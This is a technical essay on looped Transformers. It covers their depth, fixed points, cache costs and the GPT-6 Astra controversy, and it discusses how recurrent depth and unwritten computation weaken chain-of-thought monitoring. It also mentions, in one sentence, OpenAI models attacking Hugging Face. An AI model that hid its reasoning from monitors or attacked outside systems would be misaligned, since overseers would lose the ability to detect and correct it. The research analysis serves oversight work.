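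In *One Model to Loop Them All*, Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained Koi-4B to run at any of several loop counts, which they call elastic depth. The model scores an estimated 18 at one loop and 29 at four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Earlier elastic models did badly at one loop. Huginn, for example, scored 34.9% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 46.4% for an ordinary model.

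Ladhak and colleagues avoided most of this loss with three changes:

- A learned gate moves the state only part of the way towards the block's new output, starting at about 35% of the distance.
- Every training update mixes examples with one loop and examples with more.
- The network receives two extra signals, one for how far through its loops it is and one for how large its loop budget is.

The last of these resembles the step signal in the 2018 model, but it measures the budget as a fraction of the largest loop count used in training. Running more loops than that would therefore give the network a signal that did not occur in training.

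The table shows the depth of four models. Raschka gives Nanbeige's layer count in an essay that Wallstreetcn translated into Chinese as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. *LoopKV* (2026) gives the figures for Ouro and for Dory-4B, another NVIDIA model. The Dory-4B figure counts only attention layers.

| Model | Layers that run once | Layers in the loop | Loops | Layers per token |
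|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 4 | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 0 | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Dory-4B | 16 | 20 | 4 | 96 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0 | 22 | 2 | 44 |

Extra loops bring quickly diminishing returns. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* reports that accuracy grows roughly with the logarithm of total depth, so each doubling of depth adds about the same amount. In Ladhak and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter test model, going from one loop to four raises the layer count from 52 to 124 and average accuracy on ten tests by 7.25 points. The second loop accounts for 79% of that gain, compared with the roughly 44% that the logarithmic rule would predict.

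### Depth per token in Ouro

Ouro-1.4B runs its 24 layers four times, so it applies 96 layers per token regardless of prompt length. A single pass is therefore equivalent to an ordinary 96-layer Transformer in which layers 24 places apart share weights. It has the same circuit limits as any fixed-depth Transformer, which are AC^0 at constant precision and TC^0 at logarithmic precision.

Merrill and Sabharwal's looped construction for regular languages needs 89 layers for an input of 1,024 tokens and 97 for 2,048, so Ouro's 96 layers are enough for only the shorter input. Other constructions may need fewer layers, but any fixed number of layers probably fails at some input length.

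Writing tokens removes this limit on depth, as in an ordinary model, and a 1,000-token answer allows up to 96,000 layer applications in sequence. If Ouro's block could carry out one step of the parentheses machine per loop, checking 500 nested pairs, which takes 502,003 steps, would need about 125,500 tokens at four loops each, compared with 502,003 tokens at one loop each. The loops reduce the token count by a factor of four, but longer computations still need more tokens. A fixed window and fixed number format limit Ouro's written chains as they do those of any other Transformer.

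A halting mechanism does not add depth when the loop count has a preset maximum. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) includes such a maximum in its definition of a token's loop count.

### States that stop changing

Raising a trained model's maximum loop count does not give it unlimited useful depth either. Ouro becomes less accurate the further it loops past the four loops it was trained with, according to *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting*. Huginn behaves differently because its state changes less with each loop.

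The state approaches a fixed point z*. With F for the shared block and x for the input, this means that

```
z* = F(z*; x)
```

Once the network reaches z*, every further loop returns z*. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) treat a token as settled once its state changes by less than 2% in every later loop they observe. They found that tokens in Huginn settle at different loops, and that later tokens sometimes settle before earlier ones.

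A looped network can settle to a fixed point and still carry out a long computation, if it settles late enough. Suppose each position computes the parity of all bits up to its own by combining its bit with the previous position's value from one loop earlier. Position n is correct after n loops, so a string of 1,000 bits takes 1,000 loops. The network then stays at a fixed point, much as a Turing machine stays in its halting state. A network that settled after ten loops on every input could not use this method on 1,000 bits.

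Training can make early settling more likely. Huang and colleagues justify one of their shortcuts mathematically by assuming that, given the earlier tokens, each loop brings any two possible states of the current token closer together by at least a constant factor. If that factor is one half, 20 loops shrink a difference to about a millionth of its original size, which is too small to matter in 16-bit arithmetic. Earlier tokens could still delay the result, as in the parity example. In Huginn, however, the loop at which a token settles correlates only weakly (0.14) with the token's position, so there is little sign that later tokens use extra loops to continue a computation that earlier ones began.

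Two training choices encourage fixed points. Varying the loop count from batch to batch penalises states that drift after they have become useful, and gradients can also be sent back through only the last few loops. Huang and colleagues tested the second choice in models trained at exactly five loops. Running 64 loops at test time raised perplexity by more than 25% in the model trained with gradients through all five loops. The increase was at most 2% in the model trained with gradients through only the last two, which is therefore more stable, though its 59 extra loops do almost nothing.

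Stability is useful in practice because a network that keeps a correct answer avoids the overthinking described in the previous section. It also lets developers skip the intermediate states, which is why Huang and colleagues want it.

### What each loop costs

Nanbeige4.2-3B stores only 22 layers but, as Raschka points out, uses about as much computation per token as a 44-layer model, and the total grows with prompt length. By the formula in *Not All Loops Cost the Same*, Huginn performs 594,000 layer applications to read 4,000 tokens and write 500 at 32 loops per token. Reading the prompt with eight loops per token instead would reduce the total to 210,000.

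Reading the prompt with fewer loops can reduce accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' largest model, which has 1.6 billion parameters, using three loops instead of five on the prompt cut the time for 8,000-token prompts by 29% but lowered the GSM8K score from 47.9% to 44.3%. They also trained a small network to predict the settled state directly, which made reading up to 1.79 times as fast but lowered the score to 32.9%.

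Memory is often the tighter constraint. While generating text, a model stores the attention keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Each loop produces different keys and values from the same weights, so an ordinary looped model stores a separate set for every loop. *Architectures and KV Replay for Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026) stresses that sharing weights across loops does not mean sharing the cache.

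*LoopKV* gives the cache size for Ouro-1.4B as 768 KiB per token, which is the product of four loops, 24 layers, two kinds of vector (keys and values), 16 heads, 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number. A text of 32,768 tokens therefore needs a 24 GiB cache, about nine times the size of the weights at 16 bits each.

On machines with limited memory, the cache can determine whether the model is usable. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (Halloran, 2026) reports that the second pass effectively doubles peak attention memory. On a computer with 32 GiB of shared memory, processing the prompt in chunks extended the usable context by a factor of 2.7.

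The obvious remedy is to keep only the last loop's keys and values, and let later tokens read them in every loop. This works if the states have nearly settled, because the last loop's values then resemble those of the loops just before it. Huginn loses almost no accuracy on GSM8K this way, while Ouro's accuracy falls sharply. Huang and colleagues trained models of both kinds, each with one layer, then a two-layer block run five times, then one final layer. The table compares them with unlooped models at the largest size.

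| Model | Layers run per token | Layers' worth of cache | GSM8K, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 separate layers | 12 | 12 | 48.8 |
| Looped, trained at exactly five loops | 12 | 12 | 50.6 |
| The same model with a shared cache | 12 | 4 | 21.2 |
| Looped, trained at varied loop counts, shared cache | 12 | 4 | 47.9 |
| 4 separate layers | 4 | 4 | 7.2 |

Training at varied loop counts therefore recovers nearly all the accuracy with a third of the cache. For about the same training compute, the looped model still predicts text less well than the model with 12 separate layers (perplexity 3.07 against 2.89).

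Other groups report mixed results with shared caches. Ladhak and colleagues keep one cache and retain most of the gain from extra loops. *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026) reduces the main cache of a 150-million-parameter encoder-decoder model from 36 KB to 8 KB per token, if the states settle. The Nanbeige developers tried sharing, found consistently smaller gains and kept separate caches. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that one form of sharing, which earlier work had called nearly lossless, made long written reasoning worse in a larger model.

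*Closing the Loop* also reports benefits and drawbacks of looping in use. Its looped model runs 72 layers per token in three loops, as many layers as an ordinary 3.9-billion-parameter model, but its weights take up 4.6 GiB less memory. That leaves room on the same hardware for 30 texts of 4,096 tokens instead of 28. When a model that needs less compute drafted tokens for each to check, the two wrote at similar speeds, 245 tokens a second for the looped model and 251 for the ordinary one. The looped model scored 2.8 points lower on GSM8K.

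Fixed points also reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning. Normally, training runs all the loops once to produce sample answers and again to compute gradients. Huang and colleagues saved the final states from the first run and applied the block only once more, which halved the time for the gradient step. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 40.6% to 61.7% with this method and to 63.2% with the full calculation. The difference between the two methods was no larger than the variation they saw between equivalent runs.

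### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Looping became a public controversy in September 2026. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model uses "recurrent depth". Kahn (2026) writes in the Fortune article *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that the technique applies to part of the model's architecture. OpenAI's researchers did not deny using it, but said they had limited it to keep the model's reasoning legible.

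Companies read a model's chain of thought to detect unauthorised or harmful actions, but a model that does more computation between tokens may write less of it down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the AI industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the step "potentially reckless" and noted that investigators had relied on written reasoning to reconstruct how OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

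OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computation graphs of current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. Wallstreetcn and ifeng's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026) both report this statement. A computation graph links each operation to the ones whose results it uses, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations. Pachocki's comparison makes sense only for the work on a single token, since the chain grows with every token a model writes.

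Taken at face value, the statement means that Astra is a fixed-depth model. Doubling the depth does not move a network out of AC^0 or TC^0, and it does not make the 2018 argument apply. The extra depth can still matter at ordinary input lengths. In constructions that need a fixed number of layers for each doubling of the input, a network with twice the depth can handle roughly the square of the length, such as about a million tokens instead of 1,000. The theorems therefore imply that Astra does not gain a new kind of computational power, but they do not show that the added depth is harmless to monitoring.

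OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. OpenAI tested monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or both, and in practice uses monitors that read both. It wrote that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that its monitors could detect many forms of misaligned behaviour. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces the card's main passages on monitorability.

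Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or training pressure on the written reasoning. Pachocki also told critics that monitoring may become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published days after the release, Pachocki (2026) concedes that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

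Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubts that looping is the cause. Raschka thinks stronger models write shorter chains because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. Within the GPT-5.6 family, the smaller Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol harder to interpret for that reason. Raschka accepts that the system card shows a decline in monitorability but sees no evidence linking it to looping.

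Arithmetic gives Raschka some support. Suppose an older model runs 100 layers per token and writes 10,000 tokens, which makes a million sequential layer applications. A model with 200 layers can match that total with 5,000 tokens. If it solves the same problem with 2,000, it uses only 400,000 sequential layer applications, so moving written steps into the extra layers one for one cannot explain the whole reduction in tokens. The comparison with Luna and Sol is weaker evidence because it concerns the length of the reasoning. The system card also reports that Astra can accomplish more with no written reasoning.

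Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and extend it until a model's reasoning becomes entirely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, said the problem remains even if OpenAI goes no further. Pachocki's factor of two is no answer to this objection because it applies only to current models.

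### Measuring unwritten computation

The best available evidence on unwritten reasoning measures task difficulty, not the number of sequential steps. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated Astra's time horizon on mathematics without a chain of thought, meaning how long a problem it can handle, measured in human working time. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports an estimate of about 30 minutes, while its author would have expected 5 to 9 minutes from Astra's general abilities. The institute had little time for the evaluation and warned that test problems may have leaked into the training data and inflated the figure.

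That commentary presents the gap as a sign that something besides general progress has changed, and lists recurrent depth as a possible cause. But no one has shown how a time horizon depends on depth. A problem that takes a person 30 minutes may need few sequential steps if the network can recall a relevant theorem or try many approaches in parallel.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined several causes together. Lower perplexity before fine-tuning and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability and expects monitoring to get harder as models scale. The study makes it difficult to dismiss architecture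 as a cause, but it also shows that a model can get better at reasoning without a chain of thought even if it has no loop.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise finds that perplexity before fine-tuning correlates strongly with later ability to work without written reasoning. The post adds that looping can increase this ability further.

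Open models allow a more direct look inside the loop. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn on arithmetic without letting it write its steps, and searched its intermediate states for hidden ones. It found little evidence of them but did not rule them out. Huginn also solved far more GSM8K problems when it could write its steps, and extra loops did not close the gap. These results come from one 3.5-billion-parameter model from early 2025, so they are weak evidence about systems on the scale of Astra.

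### If loop counts grew with the problem

Everything so far assumes a cap on the loop count. If a developer replaced the cap with a rule such as log₂ n loops for n tokens, Ouro-1.4B would run ten loops, or 240 layers, on 1,000 tokens and 20 loops, or 480 layers, on a million. The theorems on padded networks imply that such a model could in principle solve problems such as graph connectivity in one pass, which a fixed stack probably cannot do at every input length. The depth would still be modest, but the number of layers the model could run between two tokens would have no fixed limit.

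Running one loop per prompt token would take far more compute and memory. On a 1,000-token prompt, Ouro would run 24,000 layers for every token. With a separate cache for each loop, it would store about 188 MiB per token, or 183 GiB for the whole prompt. Sharing one cache across loops would avoid this growth in memory, but it works well only when states settle, so it suits networks whose later loops change little. A long simulation has to keep changing its state until it halts.

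Language models also have a limitation that the looped constructions in earlier sections avoid. In Musat's network, each position reads both neighbours, but masking in a language model prevents a position from reading those to its right. The states of earlier tokens are fixed during generation, so a loop can change only the newest token's state. In Ouro, that state has 2,048 numbers if the model's width equals the combined size of its attention heads, or 4 KiB at 16 bits per number. Unlimited loops on that token would give the model unlimited time but a fixed amount of scratch memory.

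Blank positions after the prompt could supply more memory. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* shows that a looped model can imitate a written chain of thought by filling one position per loop. With enough blanks and loops, a model could therefore do the equivalent of an entire chain of thought without writing any of it, which is what the researchers alarmed by Astra fear. The theorems allow this, but it looks difficult in practice, because the trained networks described in the previous section accumulated small errors over the loops and seldom repaired them.

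*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Shen et al., September 2026) adds unwritten computation to models that pass a hidden state from each token to the next. It inserts one hidden "thought" token between each pair of consecutive written tokens, which doubles the layers run per written token without adding layers to the model. In models with 16 and 20 layers, the hidden token recovered 67% and 81%, respectively, of the improvement from doubling the layers, with about 48% fewer parameters than the doubled models. The added depth per written token is still constant.

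*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) goes further by carrying the decoder's final state across every token of the prompt and the answer. Each token takes a fixed 96 layer applications, 48 in an encoder and 48 in the decoder. The chain of decoder layers grows by 48 with each token, so it is 48,000 layers long after 1,000 tokens, even if they are all in the prompt. An ordinary model reading the same prompt in one pass has only its fixed depth. But the carried state and the decoder's short-range cache have a fixed size, so the only memory that grows holds encodings of the text. Zhang notes that gains in reasoning and hardware efficiency "remain to be established".
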